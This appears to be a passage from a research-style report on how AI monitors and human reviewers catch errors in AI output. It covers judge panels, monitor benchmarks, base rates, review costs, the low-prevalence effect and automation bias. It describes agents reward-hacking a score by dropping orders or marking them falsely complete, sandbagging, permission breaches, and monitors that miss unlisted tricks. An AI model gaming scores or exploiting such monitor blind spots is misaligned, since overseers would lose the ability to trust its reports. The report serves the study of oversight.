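Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected more of the invalid feedback than any other judge (53.5%), but also more of the valid feedback (16.2%). Its d′ is again about 1.1, so by this calculation it was stricter than a judge that rejected 25% of invalid feedback and 4% of valid feedback, but no better at telling good feedback from bad.

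Panels of judges did not help much either. Under majority voting, the 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, since judges tend to miss the same errors. Letting any four of the 14 veto a piece of feedback raised this to 30.9%, while the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The veto also worked better when verdicts were missing or unusable, as about 9.7% were, because a rule requiring ten votes for "valid" treats a missing vote like a vote against.

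The panel was meant to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. After repairs to the missing data, the largest error in that estimate was 4.8% with majority voting and 2.8% with the veto. This improvement could shrink on new data, because the researchers used the human labels to help choose the veto's threshold of four. The veto's d′ is about 1.2, hardly above that of one judge with a 25% hit rate and a 4% false-alarm rate, so combining 14 models added very little ability to detect errors. At the veto's rates, the panel would find about 31 of the 100 errors in the invented documents and raise about 4,500 false alarms.

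The study covers one task and uses models much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so its miss rates are weak evidence of how often current judges miss errors on other tasks.

### Newer monitors

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with a wider range of faults. It pairs each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour by AI systems with an acceptable response to the same request. The misbehaviour includes insecure code, breaches of permission, answers swayed by a hint in the question, and tricks that satisfy a test without solving the problem. The 22 language models tested as monitors showed a consistent trade-off, in which those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. Some of the difference between models is therefore probably due to their thresholds for flagging, and ranking them by miss rate alone would partly reward models for flagging more.

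Pairing makes the comparison fairer because a monitor can't succeed by learning which requests tend to go wrong. It also makes exactly half the samples faulty. On such a set, the invented monitor's precision would be 98.9%. It would be 65% at a prevalence of 2%, roughly the rate of severe cases that Transluce found for each behaviour in public coding sessions. The miss and false-alarm rates don't depend on the proportion of faulty samples in this way, but they can still change if real faults are subtler than those in the test. Yang and colleagues kept only cases of test-gaming that two experts agreed on, which makes the labels more reliable but probably leaves out some of the hardest cases.

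They also trained a small open model on 153,581 examples to test whether training would make it a better monitor. The model improved mainly on misbehaviour similar to the training examples, and the gains did not transfer reliably to new kinds. Discriminability therefore depends on the kind of error as well as on the monitor, and a single d′ for all errors can hide a kind that the monitor cannot detect at all.

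A small experiment separates threshold from ability more clearly. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a simulated task in which an AI agent matches orders with delivery records. The agent sees a score, which is the share of orders marked complete. It can raise this score without doing the work by dropping orders from the list or marking them complete with no evidence, which researchers call *reward hacking*. An agent that makes mistakes can also end up with a score above its real progress, so a useful monitor has to tell the two apart. Of 60 episodes, 14 contained an attempt to game the score and 35 were honest failures.

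| Monitor | What the prompt counted as manipulation | Attempts caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Anything that inflates the score | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two listed actions | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Anything that inflates the score | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two listed actions | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |

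(The AUROC compares the attempts only with honest failures whose score exceeded their real progress.)

With a new prompt, the small Llama model went from missing most attempts to flagging most honest failures, but the area changed little. Extra evidence had a similar effect. When the small model, using the prompt with two listed actions, also received a summary of what each action had changed, it caught 13 attempts instead of 10 but flagged 20 honest failures instead of 10. The more capable Gemini model, given identical inputs, had a better trade-off between catching attempts and flagging honest failures. The size of that improvement is very uncertain because there were only 14 attempts. The 95% interval for Gemini's area of 0.80 runs from 0.66 to 0.93. A program with two hand-written rules beat every model, catching all 14 attempts with one false alarm, because its author knew which two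 tricks to look for.

In one trick that neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned, the agent completed orders from outside the task to raise its percentage. Gemini usually described this accurately but did not flag it in any of 30 scripted episodes, even when the prompt defined manipulation by its effect on the score. The small model did flag these episodes when it had the full log, but its explanations described things that had not happened.

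A sensitive monitor can also raise more false alarms than people can check. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) starts from an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR into an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, often millions of tokens long, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help read them. *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, an OpenTools news report on what appears to be the same study, gives detection rates of about 98% for reward hacking and 71% to 81% for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), though all the sandbagging cases were synthetic. It also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

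That ratio is a precision of 40%, which reviewers might find quite tolerable, but it does not show how the monitor would perform elsewhere. If the 98% applies to these catches, the false-alarm rate was about 37% if 20% of the transcripts were faulty, and about 3% if only 2% were. On 100,000 documents with 100 errors, those rates would produce roughly 37,000 and 3,000 false alarms. Planning a reviewer's workload from a false-alarm count therefore also requires the number of sound items.

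### From a score to a probability

Prevalence also changes what a score means. Developers often train classifiers on balanced data, half faulty and half sound, because real errors are too rare to learn from. Suppose that in balanced data, 90% of the documents such a classifier scores at 0.9 are faulty. If only 1 in 1,000 documents is faulty in ordinary use, a document with the same score has about a 0.9% chance of being faulty.

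The calculation is easiest in odds, the chance of an error divided by the chance of none. Among documents that score 0.9 in the balanced data, there are nine faulty ones for every sound one, so the odds are 9 to 1. The balanced data had one sound document for each faulty one, but real work at 0.1% prevalence has 999. The odds become 9 to 999, or about 0.9%. In general,

real odds = odds from the score × (odds of an error in real work ÷ odds of an error in the training data).

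A score of 0.99 corresponds to about a 9% chance of an error, and a document must score 0.999 for an error to be as likely as not. The same distortion arises when developers keep the natural mix but give missed errors more weight in training.

The correction leaves the order of the documents unchanged, so the ROC curve and its area stay the same. It assumes that faulty and sound documents each look the same in real work as they did in training, and that only their proportions differ. It also assumes that the scores are calibrated, so that 90% of the balanced documents with a score of 0.9 are faulty. A score that a language model writes in its answer is not necessarily calibrated, and Kezendirane describes the monitors' suspicion scores as uncalibrated. Such scores have to be compared with labelled cases before anyone treats them as probabilities.

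### When a review is worth its cost

A 0.9% chance of an error sounds like a reason to ignore the flag, but whether it is depends on the costs. A review prevents a loss only if the document contains an error and the reader catches it. It pays on average when

chance of an error > cost of a review ÷ (reader's catch rate × cost of a miss).

Suppose a review costs $10 and the reader catches 70% of errors. If a missed error costs $5,000, reviewing a document that contains an error saves $3,500 on average, so a review is worth the cost when the chance of an error exceeds $10 ÷ $3,500, or about 0.29%. The document with a score of 0.9 is well worth reading, although it is almost certainly sound. If a missed error costs $20,000, the break-even point falls to about 0.07%.

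With no monitor to distinguish one document from another, each has a 0.1% chance of an error. At $20,000 a miss, that is above the break-even point, so reading everything is better than reading nothing. At $5,000 a miss, it isn't. Once the monitor has sorted the documents, the choice changes again:

| What the reader checks | Errors stopped | Cost of reading | Net saving, $5,000 miss | Net saving, $20,000 miss |
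|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 documents | 70 | $1,000,000 | −$650,000 | $400,000 |
| The 1,089 flagged documents | 63 | $10,890 | $304,110 | $1,249,110 |

Reading only the flagged documents is better in both cases, though the figures leave out the cost of running the monitor. An unflagged document has about a 0.01% chance of containing an error, and reading all 98,911 of them would cost nearly $1 million to stop seven more errors. That would be worthwhile only if each missed error cost more than about $141,000, which is quite possible when an error injures a patient or wipes a database.

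The same rule sets the threshold for a classifier with calibrated scores. For the classifier trained on balanced data, the break-even score is about 0.74 when a miss costs $5,000 and 0.42 when it costs $20,000, so there is no reason to default to the usual cut-off of 0.5.

The choice of threshold depends on the chance of an error among the extra documents that a lower threshold would flag, which is smaller than the average across all flagged documents. At the rates of Anthropic's coding monitor, using only the first pass instead of both would flag about ten more errors and 8,100 more error-free documents. About 0.13% of these extra documents contain an error, which is enough to justify reading them if a missed error costs $20,000, but not if it costs $5,000.

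All of these figures are based on a fixed catch rate of 70%, although people's threshold for flagging shifts when errors are rare. If the reader caught fewer than half of the errors when reading all 100,000 documents, reading everything would lose money even if each missed error cost $20,000.

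## Why people miss what they seldom see

Only one in every thousand of the 100,000 documents contains a serious error, and a person who read every document would find the errors harder to catch because they are so rare. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*.

The low-prevalence effect is easy to confuse with the *vigilance decrement* and *fatigue*. The vigilance decrement is a decline over time on watch, as when a guard notices fewer intruders in the third hour than in the first. Fatigue is tiredness, which makes people miss common targets too and which rest relieves. The low-prevalence effect depends on how often targets appear, so it can affect a rested person in a short session, and a break does not remove its cause. Classic vigilance experiments also use a different kind of task, in which the signal comes and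 goes, so a person can miss it through a moment's inattention. In a search task, the image stays in view until the person moves on, as a document does.

Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, measured search and vigilance in 141 students. The students looked for a rotated T among L-like shapes, once with a T in half of the displays and once with a T in 10%. Their hit rate minus their false-alarm rate averaged 56% when Ts were common and 40% when they were rare. The order was random, so tiredness probably doesn't explain the gap. In a separate 15-minute vigilance test, the students watched a stream of letters and pressed a button whenever an X followed an A. On average they did about as well in the last quarter as in the first. Those who held up better on this test also tended to do better when targets were rare, but the correlation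 of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the differences between people.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

An experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, published in 2005, started most of this research. Wolfe (2016) describes it in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. People with no screening experience looked for tools in cluttered images, whose overlapping shapes resembled those in X-rays of luggage. They searched 2,000 images at 2% prevalence and a few hundred at 50%. They missed significantly more targets at 2%, and also raised fewer false alarms. In experiments of this kind, lowering the prevalence alone has raised miss rates from about 10% to 30–40%, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

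Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, then tested radiologists at work. They chose 50 mammograms that showed cancer, including some hard cases that the original reader had missed, and 50 from women who remained free of cancer for at least two years. Over nine months, they slipped the 100 cases under fictitious names into a hospital's normal screening workflow, which raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. One of 14 radiologists read each case. All 14 had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them read all 100 cases in about three hours, knowing it was a study.

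| | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screening, about 1% prevalence | 30% | 20% |
| Study session, 50% prevalence | 12% | 27% |

Most of the cancers that the radiologists missed in ordinary screening were visible. In the study session, all six readers found the same seven of these 15 cancers, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

But the two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the study session no patient would be called back for further tests, which might have made the radiologists freer to report something suspicious. That freedom would also produce fewer misses and more false alarms. Evans and colleagues reply that radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real. A cleaner comparison was impractical, they say, because radiologists would notice if half of their patients suddenly had cancer, and a laboratory session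 at 1% prevalence would require thousands of mammograms.

A change in threshold alone does not fit the figures. Under the bell-curve assumption, d′, which measures how well the radiologists could tell cancers from healthy tissue, was about 1.4 in ordinary screening and 1.8 in the study session. If only their threshold had differed, lowering the false-alarm rate from 27% to 20% would have raised the miss rate from 12% to about 17%, not to the observed 30%. But with only 50 cases of each kind, a difference in d′ of this size could easily be due to chance.

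Wolfe suggests that low prevalence might cause perhaps half of the misses in breast screening, though one comparison of 100 cases is weak evidence for such a large share. For the invented documents, a fall as large as the one in that comparison, measured on the bell-curve scale, would take a reader from catching 70% of errors to about 45%, too few to justify reading everything even if each miss cost $20,000.

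### A higher threshold, a shorter search or a habit

One explanation is that people who seldom see a target demand more evidence before they report one, which signal detection theory calls a criterion shift. A second is that they stop searching sooner because a long search so rarely finds anything. A leading account of the effect includes both, with one threshold for calling something a target and another for ending the search.

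The third explanation is habit. After hundreds of "nothing here" responses, a person may press the usual button despite having seen the target. Fleck and Mitroff tested this by letting people correct their last answer, and the low-prevalence effect disappeared. But Peltier and Becker could not reproduce this result, nor could a separate team, and Mitroff later reported the effect again. Habit is unlikely to be the main cause, though such slips may contribute to the effect.

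The evidence for early quitting is better. In Peltier and Becker's experiment, students who took longer to decide that a display had no target scored higher when targets were rare, with a correlation of 0.79. The score subtracts false alarms, so a greater readiness to say yes does not explain the result. But the correlation does not prove that more time would help everyone. Forcing people to slow down was one of several remedies that failed in earlier experiments by Wolfe and others. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, increased detection, and they also increased false alarms.

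Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 papers, each between a condition with 1–30% prevalence and one with 40–60%. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before reporting one, with a criterion stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to tell targets from non-targets hardly differed, by 0.13 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero. Radiologists and professional baggage screeners did not differ reliably from novices.

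This supports a shifted criterion but does not rule out early quitting. Researchers calculate the criterion from hits and false alarms, not search time. Someone who quits early examines fewer items and so has fewer hits and fewer false alarms, which can look partly like a stricter criterion.

The meta-analysis's new finding is that people's criterion shifted by nearly one standard deviation more when they learned after each image whether they had been right than when they got no feedback. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people probably learn to expect nothing. In some tasks without feedback, such as spotting hazards in road scenes, the low-prevalence effect did not appear. In some classification tasks without feedback, people even counted more things as targets when real ones became scarce.

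Laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate how often readers of AI drafts miss rare errors, because those readers seldom learn whether each verdict was right. But a lack of feedback does not protect them much. Radiologists get only partial feedback in the clinic, and those in Evans's study still missed 30% of the cancers. They knew from experience that cancer is rare, and that expectation may be enough to make them miss cases.

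The size of the shift is also uncertain. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Caruso and colleagues could analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons, because the rest lacked the necessary data. Most of the low-prevalence conditions fell between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%. The criterion shift grew with the gap in prevalence, so it might be larger at the 0.1% prevalence used for the invented documents, but there are hardly any data at prevalences that low.

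### Reading text and code

Expecting that nothing is wrong could affect someone reading documents as easily as someone searching images. The effect has also appeared in tasks less like image search, such as judging whether two photographs show the same unfamiliar face. But the miss rates from image search do not apply to reading documents. A radiologist looks for something visible, while a reader may have to notice that a note omits an allergy or that a figure contradicts one three pages earlier. A reader who gave up early would skim, which is a poor way to find contradictions.

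The evidence from 2025 and 2026 on text and code is mostly indirect. The closest experiment is Anthropic's test of its coding agent, in which most paid testers approved the inserted dangerous command. The task was realistic and the danger was rare, but no comparison group saw dangerous commands often. The testers might have approved the command because danger was rare, because they did not understand the command, or because they had nothing to lose.

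*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) looks at how software developers review the work of coding agents and what makes that work hard to follow. Recent research has documented shortcuts such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Both save time and can hide an error. Developers may take these shortcuts because the agent rarely fails, but developers short of time would take the same ones with an agent that failed often.

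A direct test would give readers the same faulty documents in two batches, one with many errors and one with few, and keep the time and pay per document the same. This would be expensive because each reader would need about 167 hours to read 2,000 documents, the number of images in the 2005 experiment, at five minutes each. At 2% prevalence, each reader would see only 40 errors in that time.

### The price of attention

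People may also miss rare errors because looking for them is not worth the effort. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School proposed a model in which the pay needed to keep a reviewer attentive rises as the AI makes fewer errors. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li give a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

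In that version, the AI's draft is wrong with probability p. The reader chooses an effort level e, from 0 to 1, which the employer cannot observe. Effort costs the reader c(e), and if the draft is wrong, the reader catches the error with probability q(e). A finished document is therefore correct with probability 1 − p + p × q(e). The reader knows p and cares only about pay and effort. Pay depends only on whether finished documents are correct and cannot fall below zero.

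Suppose the employer pays a bonus R for each correct document. A reader who is indifferent to risk adds effort until the extra expected bonus equals the extra cost:

R × p × q′(e) = c′(e),

where q′ and c′ are the rates at which the catch rate and the cost rise with effort. Since the bonus is multiplied by p, halving the AI's error rate doubles the bonus needed for the same effort.

As a simple case, suppose q(e) = e, so that an effort of 0.7 catches 70% of errors. Suppose also that effort costs the reader $5 × e² per document, which is $2.45 at an effort of 0.7. The condition then becomes R × p = $10 × e.

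| Drafts with an error | Bonus per correct document needed for a 70% catch rate | Catch rate with a $10 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $70 | 10% |
| 1% | $700 | 1% |
| 0.1% | $7,000 | 0.1% |

If 0.1% of documents contain an error, a reader who makes no effort hands in correct documents 99.9% of the time. Catching 70% of the errors raises this to 99.97%. With a $10 bonus for each correct document, the reader earns an average of 0.7 cents more per document for $2.45 worth of effort.

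Much of this expense comes from paying the reader for every document that the AI got right. If the employer instead paid $7,000 for each error caught, the reader would have the same incentive, but the employer would pay for only seven documents in 10,000. The average cost would be $4.90 a document, and in this example it would stay there however rare errors became. But at five minutes a document, a full-time reader would wait about three weeks between payments and would have a strong reason to present matters of taste as errors. Yin and colleagues propose planting known AI errors in the work and paying the reader to catch them, which makes the rewards more frequent.

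They also prove that no scheme based only on whether the finished work is correct escapes the problem entirely, even with complicated bonuses. But the minimum they derive for those schemes rises much more slowly as errors become rarer. For a reader indifferent to risk, it grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so it triples when the error rate p falls from 10% to 0.1%, while the simple bonus has to grow a hundredfold.

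Other models predict a different pattern. In one version of the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), people keep up full effort until the AI's reliability passes a certain point, and then their effort drops abruptly. A theorem cannot settle which pattern is closer to the truth, because that depends on how real people respond. Even the experiments by Yin and colleagues use an assumed formula for effort instead of measurements of workers. The models also leave out professional pride and fear of blame, which may lead people to check carefully.

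Some evidence comes from real work. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed nearly 8,000 résumés. The recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, and those with a high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with a lower-quality AI or none, according to a passage from a book by Ethan Mollick that Collins (2024) quotes in *Human-AI collaboration*. This fits the idea that people try less hard when the AI is good. But a better AI also gives people better reasons to trust it, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of pay or of rare errors.

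Keeping people attentive costs less when they can tell where the AI is likely to fail. In its summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know when to look closely. A monitor can help by flagging documents for closer review. About 8% of the documents it flags contain an error, and at that rate the bonus needed for a 70% catch rate falls from $7,000 to about $85.

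### Do agents wear down their overseers?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a stronger claim in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which is that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at it ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They describe *approval fatigue*, in which people who have to approve one step after another stop paying close attention, and a slower loss of skill as the agent takes over the work. The idea that skill is lost this way goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the operators of a highly automated system get too little practice to be ready when it fails.

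Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and the evidence they cite is stronger for some parts of their claim than for others. Several studies show that people take poor shortcuts when they check AI output, such as trusting a text because it is fluent or has citations. This is evidence of weak oversight, but showing a decline requires evidence that the same people used to do better. For the decline, the paper relies on research into automation and AI assistance in other settings, developers' own accounts of tedious reviewing, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay with AI is a different activity from checking an agent's work, and a change in connectivity does not show that people miss errors.

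Mitchell and colleagues also suggest a feedback loop. Tired people approve plans that are easy to skim, developers train the agents on those approvals, and the agents learn to produce plans that are even easier to skim. This could happen wherever developers train on user approval, but they present it as a risk and give no measured case. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar argument about "oversight saturation", in which repeated requests make approval a reflex long before any failure is visible.

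Such a decline is hard to measure. One warning sign that Mitchell and colleagues propose is that people spend less time on each review while approving as many actions as before. But this would also happen if they had become quicker at the job or the agent had improved. A better test would track how many known errors the same people catch over several months. The cause of a decline would be fatigue if their catch rate recovered after a rest, and low prevalence if it recovered when errors became more common. If neither helped, they would probably have lost skill.

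Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that people only have to judge a search engine's results, but must authorise an agent's actions while a plan is unfolding. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't address the strongest objection to their claim, which is that people could stay engaged if they reviewed fewer, better-chosen items. A reader who spends five minutes on each document gets through 96 in an eight-hour day. They would come across an error about once every ten working days if they worked through all 100,000 documents, and about eight a day if they read only the flagged ones.

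Mitchell and colleagues largely accept this remedy. They recommend asking people to approve only decisions that need human judgement, leaving routine checks to software, and letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews it as a whole. Their claim therefore applies best to agents that constantly interrupt people for trivial permissions.

Selective review would probably reduce the low-prevalence effect without removing it. Errors in 8% of the documents are still rare by laboratory standards, and Peltier and Becker's students did markedly worse at 10% prevalence than at 50%. People would also be unable to catch the errors that the monitor passed.

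Skill is a further concern. *The Institutional Window* (2026) uses a model in which people learn from cases where the AI fails and lose skill through cases they do not work themselves. The share of cases they must work to keep their skill constant is

γ ÷ (φ × π + γ),

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how much a person learns from each failure, and γ is how much skill fades with each case left to the machine. Suppose one failure teaches ten times as much as one missed case erodes. People would then have to work 50% of the cases when the AI fails on 10% of them, and 99% when it fails on 0.1%.

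These figures assume that people learn nothing from checking correct work. If they learn a tenth as much from checking a correct output as from finding a failure, the share of cases they must check still rises as the AI improves, but only from about 34% to 50%, instead of to nearly all cases.

In the model, a person also loses skill with every case they don't handle. That makes sense for a radiologist when a machine takes over part of a fixed caseload, but less sense for someone who reads flagged documents full time. That reader practises all day and sees about eight errors, no matter how many sound documents go unread.

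## How a monitor's verdict changes the person's judgement

People read a document differently once they know whether a monitor has flagged it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated verdict with less checking than the case warrants. It can lead a reader to act on a false flag, for instance by "correcting" a dose that was right, or to overlook a real error because the monitor raised no flag.

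*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments in which radiologists accepted wrong AI suggestions and overlooked cancers that the AI had missed. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. In an eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI marks. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

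AI errors were far more frequent in both experiments than they would be in a screening clinic, and no patient depended on the answers, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain. The effect may not arise mainly because the advice comes from a machine. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when the researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to an AI.

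Overlooking an unflagged error matters more when errors are rare, although there are fewer chances to do it. A reader who goes through all 100,000 invented documents with the flags visible will see 999 false flags and only ten unflagged errors. The reader soon has good reason to doubt the flags, since eleven out of twelve are false, but almost no reason to doubt an unflagged document, since 98,901 out of 98,911 are sound. Overlooked errors can also cost more. If the reader acts on one false flag in five and each needless change costs $20, the total is about $4,000, whereas overlooking three more errors because they have no flag, at $5,000 each, costs $15,000.

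The same problem can arise inside a flagged document, when a reader checks the marked passage and skims the rest.

### Why the reader's own catch rate is not enough

Once the reader in the invented example can see the monitor's verdicts, the single catch rate of 70% no longer applies. The calculation needs two rates, one for flagged errors and one for unflagged errors. If the reader checks every document,

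end-to-end sensitivity = monitor's sensitivity × catch rate on flagged errors + monitor's miss rate × catch rate on unflagged errors.

Suppose the reader catches 94% of flagged errors and 39% of unflagged ones. The 94% comes from an experiment with untrained students and the 39% from the British screening readers, so the results below are only a rough guide.

| Errors flagged by the monitor, out of 100 | Errors caught by a reader who sees the verdicts | Errors caught by the reader alone |
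|---|---|---|
| 90 | 89 | 70 |
| 56 | 70 | 70 |
| 37 | 59 | 70 |

With the invented monitor, the reader catches more errors in total, but only about four of the ten that the monitor misses, instead of the seven they would catch alone. If a monitor flags fewer than about 56% of errors, the reader would do better without it. Fox and colleagues' single prompt for omissions falls below that threshold, with a sensitivity of about 37%. The calculation assumes that readers trust a poor monitor as much as a good one, but people who discovered how much it missed would probably become more careful.

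### Testing people and AI together

*Joint Activity Testing* measures this effect directly. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University have worked on the method since 2020. They choose cases where the AI ranges from right to badly wrong, have people work on those cases with and without the AI's help, and report the results for each level of AI performance instead of one average.

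AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a test of this kind that its writers published in *npj Digital Medicine* the same year. In the test, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for the patient. The scale ran from 0 to 10, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). A good rating was high for a patient heading for an emergency and low otherwise. Every case displayed vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, participants also saw the AI's estimate of the percentage chance of an emergency, its annotations of the relevant data, both, or neither.

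Participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants told emergencies from other patients on their own. For example, if they rated emergencies at 7 and other patients at 4 on average without AI, a 100% loss would mean rating an emergency at about 4, the same as other patients.

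Participants given a misleading AI prediction got cases wrong that they handled easily by themselves. The AI struggled with these cases, so the two had seemed to complement each other. Morey and his co-authors argue that participants made these errors because they did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong, not because they lacked effort.

An average would hide most of this. If every prediction either improved performance by 60% or worsened it by 110%, the AI would help on average as long as fewer than about 35% of its predictions were misleading. A hospital that looked only at the average could approve the AI without noticing the harm to patients whose predictions were misleading. The published extremes do not show how common misleading predictions would be on a real ward, and nearly all the participants were students. The researchers say that experience does not reliably predict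 who recovers from an AI's mistakes, but in Dratsch's experiment very experienced radiologists lost much less accuracy than beginners.

A similar test for the invented monitor would measure the reader's catch rate separately for flagged and unflagged errors, and count how often the reader acted on a false flag. It would need extra unflagged errors, since ten in 100,000 documents are too few to measure a catch rate. But the low-prevalence effect would be weaker on a test set with many errors, so readers would probably miss a smaller share of them than in ordinary work.

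### Judging before seeing the verdict

One possible remedy is to have people make their own judgement before seeing the monitor's. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this with participants who had no training in reading mammograms. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas of an image, in this case with a red box.

In each condition, participants judged 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. The box was in the right place on 60 of the cancers, in the wrong place on 20 and absent from 20. It also appeared on 225 of the 900 healthy images. The first experiment compared boxes shown with the image with boxes that participants could ask for after answering. The second compared boxes shown with the image with boxes that always appeared after the participant's first answer, which the participant could then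 change.

| Experiment | When the box appeared | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | With the image | 26% | 30% |
| 1 | On request | 32% | 17% |
| 2 | With the image | 29% | Not significantly different |
| 2 | After a first answer | 21% | Not significantly different |

Offering help on request led to fewer false alarms but more misses. Participants asked for it on only 34% of images, and they did not ask reliably more often when there was a cancer. In every condition, a box on a healthy image increased false alarms.

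Judging the image before seeing the software's box reduced misses overall. The benefit came from images where the box was in the wrong place. When the box was in the right place, participants missed 11% of cancers if they judged first and 6% if they saw the box immediately, perhaps because some stuck to their first answer. When there was no box, the order made no reliable difference.

That benefit is hard to interpret because participants had to say whether there was a cancer, but not where. Someone who changed a "no" to a "yes" because of a box on healthy tissue would get credit for finding a cancer elsewhere in the image. The second answer took about half a second on average, compared with 1.3 seconds for the first, and Kunar infers that participants were trusting the box and not searching again. If that were the whole explanation, false alarms should have risen too, and they did not. Similarly,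 a reader might reject a draft document because of a false flag on page two and so happen to stop a real error on page five, but the error would survive if someone then fixed only page two.

Judging first could increase total misses when the monitor is good. If Kunar's overall rates count every cancer equally, they imply that participants missed 64% of cancers without a correct box when they saw the boxes immediately, and 36% when they judged first. If the overall rates instead give equal weight to correct, misplaced and absent boxes, the figures are 41% and 26%. With the invented monitor, people who judged first would miss four or five more of the 90 flagged errors and catch at most about three more of the ten unflagged ones. On these figures, judging first reduces total misses only if more than about 15% of errors lack a correct flag under the first assumption, or 26% under the second.

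People may also search less carefully if they know help is coming. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people examined less of an image on their first look when they expected computer marks afterwards. Kunar replies that participants who judged first still missed fewer cancers overall, but their first search may still have been less careful.

*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that people matching photographs of faces performed much worse when the AI's advice was inaccurate. It cites preliminary evidence from two other studies that deciding before seeing the AI's advice reduces over-reliance. The face-matching experiments and Kunar's tested people only on images. Reading a document for five minutes before seeing a monitor's verdict would take far longer than glancing at a mammogram, and it isn't clear that deciding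 first would still reduce over-reliance.

### Withholding the all-clear

A monitor's display can also affect how people treat the items it does not flag. In Patterson and Kunar (2024), *The message matters*, the software marked suspected cases with a message beside the mammogram, either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely", instead of a box on the image. Some participants saw no message with the remaining images, while others saw a matching all-clear, "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

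The 152 participants, recruited through a university panel, each saw one version of the messages and judged 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. The software classified two thirds of the images correctly. It flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images.

Participants who saw an all-clear missed more cancers than those who saw messages only on suspected cases, and raised about as many false alarms. The effect was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in misses that other factors left unexplained. Participants missed the fewest cancers when suspected cases carried the message "Cancer Present" and the rest carried no message. Patterson and Kunar recommend testing that version in clinics.

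The evidence for withholding the all-clear is stronger than the evidence for the definite wording, because across all four versions the choice between "present" and "likely" made no significant difference to misses. When "Cancer Likely" appeared only on suspected cases, participants missed a larger share of the cancers with the message than of those without it, and this result remains unexplained. No group worked without messages, so the study cannot show whether any version was better than having no software.

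A document monitor could withhold the all-clear by leaving out labels such as "No errors found". This takes almost no effort, so it is worth trying even though the evidence comes only from images. It can't remove the problem, because readers still know that a document without a flag has passed the monitor's check.

Warnings about the monitor's limits might also help. Patterson and Kunar cite an earlier experiment, also using mammograms, in which people relied less on detection software after the researchers described it as more fallible.

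### Showing evidence and training readers

A monitor could show the evidence for each flag so that the reader can check it. The nurses' test is relevant because it used charts and numbers, not medical images. Adding annotations of the relevant data to the AI's prediction did not significantly change the results. Annotations alone helped the nurses when they were good and harmed their judgement when they were misleading, but both effects were weaker than with the prediction. Ohio State University reports that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect of the annotations, even when the data did not support the prediction.

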